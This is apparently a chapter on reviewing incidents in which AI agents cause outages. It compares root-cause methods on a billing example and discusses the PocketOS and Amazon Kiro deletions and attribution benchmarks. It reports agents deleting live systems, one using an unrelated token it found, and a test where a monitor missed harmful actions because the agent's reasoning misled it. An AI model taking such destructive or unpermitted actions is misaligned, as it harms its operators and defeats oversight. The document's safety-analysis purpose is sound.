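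The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's own simulation of these incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions than AISI did, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Both organisations found Mythos 5 far worse than the other two, so the comparison between models seems more reliable than any single rate. Similarly, the reviewers of the billing example can trust the difference between 40% and 5% more than they can trust 40% as a forecast of the agent's behaviour at work.

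The agent's reasoning can also mislead whoever counts the results. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Graders of a replay, whether human or AI, should therefore judge the commands before reading the explanations.

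Reviewers can't rerun the engineer, so they have to rely on the substitution test to assess the engineer's part in the incident. A replay that approves everything the agent requests measures what would happen with an approver who never refuses. The engineer's original request is easier to test because it is only text. The reviewers could replace it with "clear the stuck job without changing anything else" and run the agent another 60 times.

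## Combining human, AI and organisational causes in one analysis

The reviewers in the billing example now have findings about the agent, the approval and the company's set-up. They still need a method for relating these findings, and their choice can change which causes they identify. Four common methods, all older than today's AI agents, give quite different results for the same outage.

### Five whys

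In five whys, reviewers state the problem, ask why it happened, and ask why again about each answer, usually about five times. They treat the last answer as the root cause. The method comes from Toyota's factories, and many hospitals and software companies now teach it. Two engineers in the same meeting could produce these chains:

| Question | Chain ending at the approver | Chain ending at the agent |
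|---|---|---|
| Why did billing go down? | A command deleted the live environment | A command deleted the live environment |
| Why did the command run? | The engineer approved it | The agent proposed it |
| Why? | The one-line summary looked routine | Rebuilding everything was one way to clear the stuck job |
| Why was that enough? | The engineer didn't ask what the command would delete | The agent didn't check where the backups were |
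| Why not? | The engineer had got used to approving quickly | The model often chooses large repairs without checking first |
| Likely fix | Retrain the engineer | Change the model |

Every answer in the table is reasonable, but the chains diverge at the second question. From then on, one reviewer asks only about the engineer and the other only about the agent, and neither gets to the delete rights. Whoever answers the second question therefore largely decides the outcome.

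The patient-safety researcher Alan Card argued in 2017 that hospitals should stop using five whys to investigate harm. In Card's example, a patient receives someone else's medicine. One team might trace the error to a badly designed wristband printer, and another to a shortage of nurses and the culture behind it. A fuller diagram of the case contained more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that found one or two would have less than 3% of them. Card also rejected the assumption that the last answer is the best place to act. If nurses couldn't give a medicine without checking the wristband, the printer's design would matter much less.

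The 3% figure is a little unfair, since no hospital could act on 75 causes and many of them would barely matter. But Card's point that two competent teams can reach different root causes doesn't depend on the number of causes. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) calls the method's result "a very superficial review" and advises against relying on five whys for incidents in complex systems.

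Five whys is still reasonable for a small near miss within one team. For anything larger, reviewers could build separate chains of whys from the agent's choice, the approval and the access rights, but another method would be better.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the conditions that combine to produce it. Analysts join conditions with an AND gate if all of them must hold and an OR gate if any one is enough. If they have a probability for each condition, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

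In the billing example, the top event is that an agent deletes a live environment while clearing a stuck job. Three conditions must all hold:

- The agent proposes a destructive command. The replay put this at 0.40.
- The approver misses it. A figure of 0.85 is close to the miss rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.
- The engineer's role allows the deletion. Suppose one engineer in ten has such a role, which gives 0.10.

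0.40 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.034

The company can therefore expect about 34 deletions in every 1,000 tasks of this kind. The engineer in the example had delete rights, so in that case the last figure is 1 and the risk is 0.34 per task. All of the risk comes from the few people who have those rights, which the average does not show.

Unlike five whys, a fault tree lets the company compare fixes before paying for them.

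| Change | Calculation | Deletions per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.10 | 34 |
| Replace the tired approver with a careful one who misses 40% | 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 16 |
| Add a second approver who misses 40% | 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.10 | About 14 |
| Add the missing sentence to the runbook | 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.10 | About 4 |
| Remove delete rights from every role | 0.40 × 0.85 × 0 | 0 |

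The second approver cuts the risk from 0.034 to 0.0136 only if the two people err independently. They probably tend to make the same mistakes, because both see the same one-line summary and neither knows where the backups are.

This overlap alone can't change the estimate much. If the second approver really misses only 40% of destructive requests, both approvers together can't miss more than 40%, and the risk can't exceed 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.016. The bigger danger is that the second approver stops being careful. People may skim a request that a colleague has already approved, and the first approver may relax because someone else will look. If the second approver misses everything the first one misses, the risk goes back to 0.034. A second approver would be more useful with different information, such as a list of everything the command will delete.

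The zero in the last row is also too optimistic, because a fault tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of. An agent that lacks the right to delete something might find a password or token with more access. If 5% of engineers' computers contain one, the third condition needs an OR gate, and its probability becomes 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. The original risk is then about 49 deletions per 1,000 tasks, and removing the rights from every role still leaves 17.

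Fault trees are most useful when reviewers have measured some of the rates and need to choose between fixes. They don't show why the company granted the delete rights or relied so heavily on approval. This tree also leaves out the backups, because their location affected how long the outage lasted, not whether the deletion happened.

### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a set of codes for classifying the causes of accidents. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US military aviation, drawing on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen only when there are failures in several layers of an organisation. An analyst looks for causes at four levels.

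| Level | What it covers | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule violations by the people closest to the accident | The engineer approves the request |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication, equipment and surroundings | 40 earlier approvals; a one-line summary |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor guidance, badly planned work, known problems left alone | Nobody limited the number of approvals or reviewed the role |
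| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | The company made approval its main safeguard; the runbook was incomplete |

The upper levels keep reviewers from ending the analysis at the engineer, which clearly improves on the first chain of whys. However, no category fits the agent's choice well. An analyst could code it as an unsafe act, perhaps a "decision error", but the usual preconditions, such as tiredness or poor teamwork, don't explain it, and there are no codes for a model's training or system prompt.

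The analyst could instead treat the agent as part of the technological environment, which is a precondition. The engineer's approval would then be the only unsafe act recorded, and anyone who later counted unsafe acts would find one human error and no AI error. That result would be wrong even if the engineer had been careless, because the agent also made a choice.

Reviewers would do better to record the agent's proposal and the human's approval as two separate acts. They could use HFACS to explain the approval, and the system and contextual factors from Ezell and colleagues to explain the proposal. The resulting records won't be fully comparable with older ones, but giving the agent a code meant for people would only make them look comparable.

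HFACS suits an organisation with dozens of incidents to compare. For a single outage, it mostly sorts facts that the reviewers already have and doesn't show how those facts affected one another.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method that better suits mixed teams of people and software. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, she proposed using systems theory to explain accidents and get beyond assigning blame. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system under control. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* adds that unsafe interactions between parts can cause an accident even if none of the parts failed.

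The billing example is close to such a case. The command worked as intended, the prompt displayed what its designers had chosen, and the engineer's role had exactly the permissions someone had granted it.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies STAMP to a past accident. Reviewers begin with a safety constraint, a condition the system should have maintained. Here, the constraint could be that no agent deletes a live system until somebody has checked what would be lost. They then draw the control structure, with instructions going down and information coming back up.

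```
Managers
  ↓ targets, rules for using the agent       ↑ jobs cleared, outages
Deploying team and infrastructure team
  ↓ access rights, prompt design, runbook    ↑ fault reports
Engineer
  ↓ request, approval                        ↑ one-line summary
AI agent
  ↓ commands                                 ↑ command output
Live billing environment and its backups
```

Anyone or anything in this diagram that issues instructions, including the agent, is a controller. For each controller, the reviewers ask what it was responsible for, what it believed about the system, and why its action seemed right. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on STAMP, calls those beliefs the controller's process model.

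| Controller | Responsible for | Believed | Why the action seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Clearing the job without wider damage | Had no information that the backups were in the same environment | Rebuilding would clear the job, and the runbook gave no reason not to |
| Engineer | Refusing harmful requests | The request was routine | The day's other 40 requests had caused no trouble |
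| Deploying team | The agent's access and the prompt | Engineers would check each request | Using the engineer's role was quick, and approval seemed to cover the risk |
| Infrastructure team | Usable backups | Nobody would delete the whole environment | Nearby backups were convenient to restore |
| Managers | Workload and rules | Approval made the agent safe | Jobs were getting done |

The last three rows are guesses that interviews would have to confirm. For the agent, "believed" means the information its choice depended on, which reviewers can test. The replay showed that the sentence missing from the runbook mattered, so missing information is a good explanation here. It doesn't explain well why Mythos 5 kept attacking despite plenty of evidence that its target was real. In a case like that, reviewers should look for the cause in the model's training or instructions.

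CAST reveals a problem that is hard to see with the other methods. The deploying team relied on the engineer to catch dangerous requests, while the engineer assumed that the company had given the agent safe access. The diagram also shows that managers were not told how many requests each person was approving, so they had little chance of noticing that human review was becoming less effective.

The method takes far longer than five whys and needs honest answers from people in several teams and often a vendor. It doesn't give probabilities or rank the problems it finds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comforting assumption that one cause explains an accident and that fixing it will prevent the next. This risk is a good reason to delay choosing a cause to report.

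A CAST analysis is worth the effort for a serious incident involving several teams or companies. The reviewers could then use a fault tree to compare the proposed fixes.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

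The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the delete command. Crane says nobody had asked for the deletion, and he mentions no approval prompt. The volume contained live data, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

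Four parties each had part of the control:

- PocketOS kept the token, which Crane had created for managing web domains. He believed it could do nothing else.
- Cursor controlled which commands the agent could run. Crane relied on its advertised safeguards and on written rules against destructive commands.
- The model chose the deletion. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. This is a lead to test and not, as Crane presents it, a confession.
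- Railway decided what a token could do and how deletion worked. On its dashboard, a deleted volume remained recoverable for 48 hours, but a command sent through its API took effect immediately.

Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Whoever is right, the problem for a CAST reviewer is that Crane had a mistaken belief about the token and nothing corrected it. The dispute does affect the fix, since Railway would need either new kinds of token or a clearer way to choose between the existing ones.

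The safeguards in this incident were also not independent of each other. Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive actions, and Crane is dismayed that they failed together. But both were text that the same model had to follow, so whatever led it to ignore one could easily lead it to ignore the other. Similarly, a single command could delete both the volume and its backups.

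Much of the disruption came from what happened after the deletion. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the data was recoverable, and he had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Railway had separate disaster backups all along, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. A review limited to why the agent deleted the volume would miss these recovery problems.

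Public accounts of the case give different causes. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Railway's chief executive told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, although Railway also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. The AI Incident Database also mentions the broad token and lists PocketOS as the deployer. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would treat two of the four controllers as one. None of these accounts includes an explanation from Cursor or Anthropic, so a full CAST analysis would still have two large gaps.

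### Whether analysts agree

Two teams using CAST or HFACS on the same AI incident might reach different findings, and there is little direct evidence on how often they would agree. The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked experts to find the faulty step in logs of failed agent runs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 task failures. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling the agent and step responsible. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept its experts' disagreements instead. The three experts worked separately on 289 logs and differed over the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Sometimes they disagreed about what the agents should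 have done, such as whether to search the web before writing code.

Experts would probably agree more about a deleted database than about a failed web search, but agreement can also come from a convention. When correcting any one of several errors would have saved a run, Zhang and colleagues count the earliest as the cause. If a person approved an agent's proposal, this rule would always favour blaming the agent, because the proposal came first. A rule that picked the last chance to prevent the harm would always favour blaming the approver. Reviewers should agree on any such rule before they look at the evidence.

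### Using AI to find the cause

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the labelling. With GPT-4o, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. No method achieved both results. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

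Later tests of the step-by-step method gave somewhat better results. In *DeFA* (2026), the method found the exact step in 22 to 27% of Who&When cases and came within three steps in about 60%. In *ReCast* (2026), which used newer models including GPT-5.6 Luna, it found the step in 16 to 32% of cases across Who&When and TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Both papers used the method as a baseline for their own, so the best tools probably do better.

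High scores can be misleading, though. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs. Researchers had inserted one error into each. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56 to 59% of the runs. A simple classifier that looked only at the words of each step, without comparing steps, found it every time. Inserting the errors had evidently left clues in the text. In nearly every run, for example, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error.

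On another benchmark, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall but found only 20% of the errors that agents had made naturally, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. A company considering one of these tools should therefore test it on its own past incidents rather than on planted errors.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an even simpler shortcut, always blaming the last step, was right 67 to 96% of the time on the failures they studied. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In the others, the agent had left the task unfinished without making success impossible, and the last step was labelled decisive by convention. The decisive step is much clearer when an agent deletes a database. Even so, reviewers should be suspicious of a tool that always names a single step.

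In et al. are more optimistic, arguing that models score badly partly because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they ran a model several times on the same log, its different answers often matched those of different experts. Reviewers could also run a model several times and investigate every step that comes up repeatedly.

These tools would be of little help to the reviewers of the billing example. They look for a faulty step or agent in a log, so they cover only the bottom level of the control structure. The log doesn't record why the company granted the delete rights or put the backups in the same environment.

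AI may be more useful for finding patterns across many incidents. Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual failures, but all of them correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes how the online retailer Zalando used language models to analyse thousands of its postmortems in hours instead of days. The analysis also pointed to repeated configuration mistakes, which led to an automated check that Zalando credits with preventing 25% of later database and storage incidents.

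Zalando's tool tended to attribute incidents to whatever technology a report mentioned, which Kolesnikov calls "surface attribution error". An early version reported a nonexistent failure of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, because the name appeared in the title of a linked document. Stricter instructions and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the problem, but about 10% of attributions were still wrong in this way. Zalando's staff initially checked every output and later checked a random 10 to 20%.

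A similar tool could easily count an outage as an AI incident because an engineer had used an AI agent to repair the damage. It could also miss an agent's role in causing an incident. Zalando instructed its model to report only connections that the text states explicitly, so if the billing postmortem said only that "an engineer deleted the environment", the tool would have no basis for mentioning the agent. Anyone using such a tool to count AI incidents should therefore also check a sample of the reports in which it found no AI.

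## Naming the root cause and dividing responsibility

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon develops and sells. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the person using it. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such a change, but not in this case.

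In a rebuttal published the same day, Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

The newspaper and Amazon disagree mostly about which of the agreed facts to call the cause of the December outage. According to *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), an opinion column, AWS has confirmed that its AI system deleted and recreated the environment. An AWS spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer had misunderstood how much access they had. The newspaper and Amazon also dispute a second outage, which Amazon told GeekWire took place outside AWS.

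Neither account includes the approval prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineer approved this deletion, had given standing permission or never saw a request. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Amazon wouldn't tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied, and the columnist guesses that the question was vague.

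### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right that engineers also delete live systems by hand, so such outages don't require AI. But that doesn't show that AI played no part in this one, because it isn't evidence that the outage would have happened without AI. The same argument would also rule out the misconfigured role as a cause, since engineers with correct permissions sometimes delete the wrong thing too.

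A better question is what would have happened if the engineer had done the same work by hand with the same role. The engineer might have made a small repair and never discovered the extra permissions, or might have rebuilt the environment just as Kiro did. Amazon could test this by replaying Kiro's task and giving the same task to some engineers, but it hasn't published any such test. It did say it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is true, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people on average could still have made this one.

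However, the access fault was real, and Amazon could fix it without waiting for a better model. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether the command came from Kiro, another program or an engineer. That makes the overly broad role a strong candidate for root cause.

"User error" is a poor name for it, though, because the engineer may have had nothing to do with setting up the role. The best-known safeguard Amazon added afterwards was mandatory peer review for production access, so the company evidently thought the lack of a second check was worth fixing too. Amazon also had a commercial reason to write "not AI", since it sells Kiro. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon gave a similar explanation for an AI-related incident among its retail outages of March 2026.

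The OECD's incident monitor lists the December outage as an AI incident (*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, 2026). An agent's action and a bad permission setting can both cause the same outage, so naming one as a cause does not rule out the other.

### Why people pick one cause

The usual test for a cause is counterfactual, meaning that reviewers check whether the outcome would still have happened without it. In the billing example, the agent's proposal, the engineer's approval and the delete rights all pass because the deletion needed each of them. The location of the backups fails if the outcome is "the environment was deleted" but passes if it is "billing was down for five hours", because a separate backup would probably have shortened the outage. Reviewers should therefore agree on the wording of the outcome before they test any causes.

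The test also includes conditions that nobody would report, such as the electricity supply. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people disregard normal conditions and pick out an abnormal one as the cause. A house fire needs oxygen, but investigators blame the dropped cigarette. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and some leaks in, they blame the oxygen.

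Hart and Honoré also observed that people who trace causes backwards tend to stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. The billing engineer didn't know what the command would delete, so the approval was not informed in this sense, even though an approval can look like such an act.

Later experiments support the idea that norms affect causal judgments. In a 2008 study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving the receptionist without a pen for an important message. The problem would not have occurred unless both had taken pens, but participants mostly said that the professor had caused it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports that people tend to see an event as a better explanation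 if they consider it more responsible for the outcome.

This may explain much of the argument over Kiro, because people inside and outside Amazon would find different things abnormal. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of the relevant staff to use Kiro every week, so an engineer running Kiro was normal there, and the abnormal part was a role with too many permissions. Most newspaper readers find an AI that deletes its owner's service far more remarkable than a permission setting.

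The abnormal factor in an incident isn't always the one that most needs fixing. Suppose engineers at the billing company had held delete rights for ten years and the company had added the agent last month. Reviewers would naturally focus on the agent, but the old rights would make the next new tool just as dangerous.

### Degrees of responsibility

The counterfactual test doesn't work when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the company lets a command run if either of two people approves it, and both do. Without the first approval, the command would still have run because of the second, and vice versa. Neither approval passes the test, even though the command could not have run without at least one of them.

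Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a solution in 2004. They measure how close each factor came to making the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor. If the deletion needed both the proposal and the approval, k is 0 for each, and each scores 1. If either of two approvals was enough and both people gave one, one approval would have to be removed before the other mattered, so k is 1 and each approver scores 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

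These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives shares that add up to exactly 1. Calculating it involves adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's share is the proportion of orders in which adding it completes a set sufficient for the harm.

One proposal and two approvals, either of which is enough, can arrive in six orders. Each approver completes the set in only one order, when their approval comes after the proposal and before the other approval. The proposal completes it in the other four.

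| What the deletion needed | Counterfactual test | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and approval | Both pass | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Proposal and either of two approvals, both given | Only the proposal passes | Proposal 1, approvers 1/2 each | Proposal 2/3, approvers 1/6 each |
| Proposal, approval and delete rights | All pass | 1 each | 1/3 each |

The first and last rows can describe the same incident. Adding the delete rights to the list of necessary conditions reduces the engineer's Shapley share from a half to a third, though the engineer's conduct hasn't changed. With eight conditions on the list, the share would be an eighth. Anyone who wants a smaller share therefore has a reason to make the list longer.

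Chockler and Halpern's scores don't have this weakness, but they give every necessary condition a 1, so reviewers can't use them to choose which one to fix. The scores do seem to match how people think about responsibility. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to judge responsibility within groups that played a triangle-counting game. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's predicted the judgments better than either the simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer.

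None of these scores accounts for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern handle this with a separate measure called blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to bear, given the probabilities they assigned before acting. Suppose the engineer thought there was one chance in 1,000 that "recreate the environment" would delete a live system. The engineer's responsibility would be 1, but the blame would be 0.001.

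Reviewers can instead use the probabilities a person should have assigned. If the prompt had read "delete the live billing system", that probability would have been close to 1, and so would the blame. To apply the formula, reviewers therefore still have to decide what the engineer should have known, and the substitution test is better suited to answering that question.

### Comparing the AI with unaided work

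Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares can put more blame on whoever contributes more to the work. With their own model, they assess whether people working without the AI would have made the same mistake. The model covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

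Qi and colleagues call an error avoidable if people alone would have got the case right, and they hold the AI and the designer of the hand-over responsible for it. They call an error inevitable if people alone would also have got the case wrong. The person is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI passed the case on. If the AI kept the case, the AI and the designer are responsible, because the AI should have passed it on even though doing so would not have prevented the error.

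They tried this on chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors:

- 73 were avoidable.
- 83 were inevitable, and the AI had not passed them on.
- 2 were inevitable, and the AI had passed them on.

The stand-in doctor was therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors. A real doctor might have done worse, since real doctors get tired and can be influenced by the AI's suggestions.

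The model doesn't quite fit approval prompts because it assumes that the person receives the whole case, and the billing engineer received one line. If an engineer working by hand would have left the environment alone, the deletion was avoidable, and under Qi and colleagues' rule the agent and the designer of the prompt would be responsible for it. This seems about right for the billing example, but an engineer who approved a prompt that clearly described the deletion would also be excused. The agent's share of the responsibility would have to pass to somebody who can answer for it, such as the vendor or the team that deployed the agent.

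The comparison with unaided work is still useful. The company could ask ten engineers to clear a similar stuck job by hand in a test environment. If none of them rebuilt it, the reviewers would have good evidence that using the agent made the deletion more likely.

### How crash investigators and juries decide

Investigators and courts have already had to divide responsibility between distracted drivers and automated cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

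The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design relied on the human operator for emergency braking. The operator was looking at her phone until about one second before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were further factors.

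In its findings, the board discusses the car's failure to recognise a pedestrian, but it doesn't include that failure in the probable cause or among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had switched off the car maker's own emergency braking, cut operators per car from two to one, and rarely checked what operators were doing.

The website Visual Expert criticises the board's division of causes as "highly surprising", because the board accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation. But the board also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which supports its decision. The operator could have seen the danger by looking up, whereas reading the prompt more carefully would not have shown the billing engineer the backups.

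The board's recommendations are more useful to an incident reviewer than its choice of probable cause. It named the operator's inattention as the cause, but addressed all six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies. The board asked these organisations to change how they managed inattention.

More recent findings connect the human failure to the automation more directly. In 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In the Philadelphia crash, investigators said the driver failed to respond because of alcohol and distraction "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the system. They listed Ford's failure to limit speed properly as a contributing factor. The driver's failure still comes first, but the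 first sentence of the finding also mentions the automation.

In August 2025, the jury in a Florida lawsuit over a 2019 crash put 33% of the fault on Tesla. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla had argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

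The jury needed a percentage to work out how much Tesla owed. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to roughly $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, so the percentage determined less than a fifth of the total.

A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

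The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot could run, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The jury agreed. A reversal on appeal would not show that those features are a bad idea, because the appeal court has to decide what Florida law required of a car built in 2019.

### When to use percentages

A safety review should avoid assigning percentages of responsibility. As with Shapley shares and attributable fractions, the facts don't determine a single correct way to divide responsibility. Percentages also give everyone in the review a reason to argue for a lower share, and the easiest way to do that is to leave something out of their account.

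One advantage of assigning percentages is that reviewers have to set priorities. An unordered list of nine contributing factors doesn't help a small engineering team much. But a company can instead set priorities by estimating how many future incidents each fix would prevent. Those estimates are uncertain too, though the company can at least check them later.

If money has to be divided, someone will need to express fault as a percentage. Suppose the billing outage cost $300,000, and the vendor's contract makes it liable in proportion to its fault. If the two companies agree that the vendor was 20% at fault, it pays $60,000. An insurer that has paid the claim might want a similar figure before trying to recover money from the vendor.

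Lawyers and insurers should negotiate the division of fault separately, after the reviewers have finished, because it depends on contracts and duties that the reviewers may know little about. It also shouldn't affect the repairs. Even if the vendor accepted 90% of the fault, the company would still need to remove the delete rights.

### Writing the finding

The reviewers now have to choose. A bad finding for the billing example might read:

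> Root cause: human error. The engineer approved a destructive command without checking it. Engineers should read approval prompts carefully.

That statement leaves out the agent and doesn't explain why the approval seemed reasonable, although every fact in it is correct. "The AI agent malfunctioned and deleted the billing system" would be just as bad, because nothing malfunctioned and it leaves out the approval.

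A better finding would be:

An AI agent proposed recreating the live billing environment to clear one stuck job, and an engineer approved it. The command deleted the environment and its backups, and billing was down for five hours. The root cause was that the agent worked through the engineer's role, which allowed it to delete live systems. The task did not require this right, and the engineer did not know that the role included it. The runbook contributed because it did not give the location of the backups. In replays, the agent proposed deletion in 24 of 60 runs with the original runbook and in 3 of 60 with the location added. Two other contributing factors were that the approval prompt was a one-line summary that did not list what the command would delete, and that the engineer had already approved 40 requests that day. Keeping the backups in the environment they were supposed to protect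 also contributed by making the outage longer. It has not been established why the agent preferred a rebuild to a smaller repair.

The delete rights are a good choice of root cause because the deletion needed them, the company controls them, and removing them helps regardless of what an agent proposes or who is on duty. The location of the backups is also a reasonable choice, since moving them would protect the company from a fire or a malicious employee as well. Either is a much better choice than the engineer's six seconds. The chair can check a draft by imagining that a different engineer had been working that afternoon. If the stated cause would disappear, the reviewers have probably described a person rather than a condition the company can fix.

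A root cause statement should be specific enough for somebody to act on. "Inadequate access controls" could describe almost any company, while "the role allowed the agent to delete live systems" identifies the setting to change. The US Department of Veterans Affairs teaches its hospital reviewers to avoid vague negative words like "inadequate" and to give a preceding cause for every human error. The second rule is especially useful when a person approved the agent's action, because it keeps the review from stopping at the approver.

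### Ranking the fixes

Hospital reviewers often rank corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Physical changes and hard limits come first, and training and written policies come last. A ranking for the billing example could look like this.

| Strength | Action | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Give the agent its own identity, without the right to delete live systems | The agent finds another credential |
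| Strong | Keep backups in a separate account that the agent and the engineer's role can't change | Nobody tests whether the backups can be restored |
| Medium | Require a dry run, and show the approver everything the command will delete | The approver doesn't read the list |
| Medium | Let harmless requests run without a prompt, so that the remaining ones stand out | Somebody classifies a dangerous request as harmless |
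| Medium | Require a second approver for changes to live systems | The second person trusts the first |
| Weak | Add the location of the backups to the runbook | The agent uses a different runbook, or a new model ignores the sentence |
| Weak | Tell engineers to read prompts carefully | They are busy |

Amazon introduced peer review for production access, which would be a medium-strength fix on this scale, and staff training, which would be a weak one.

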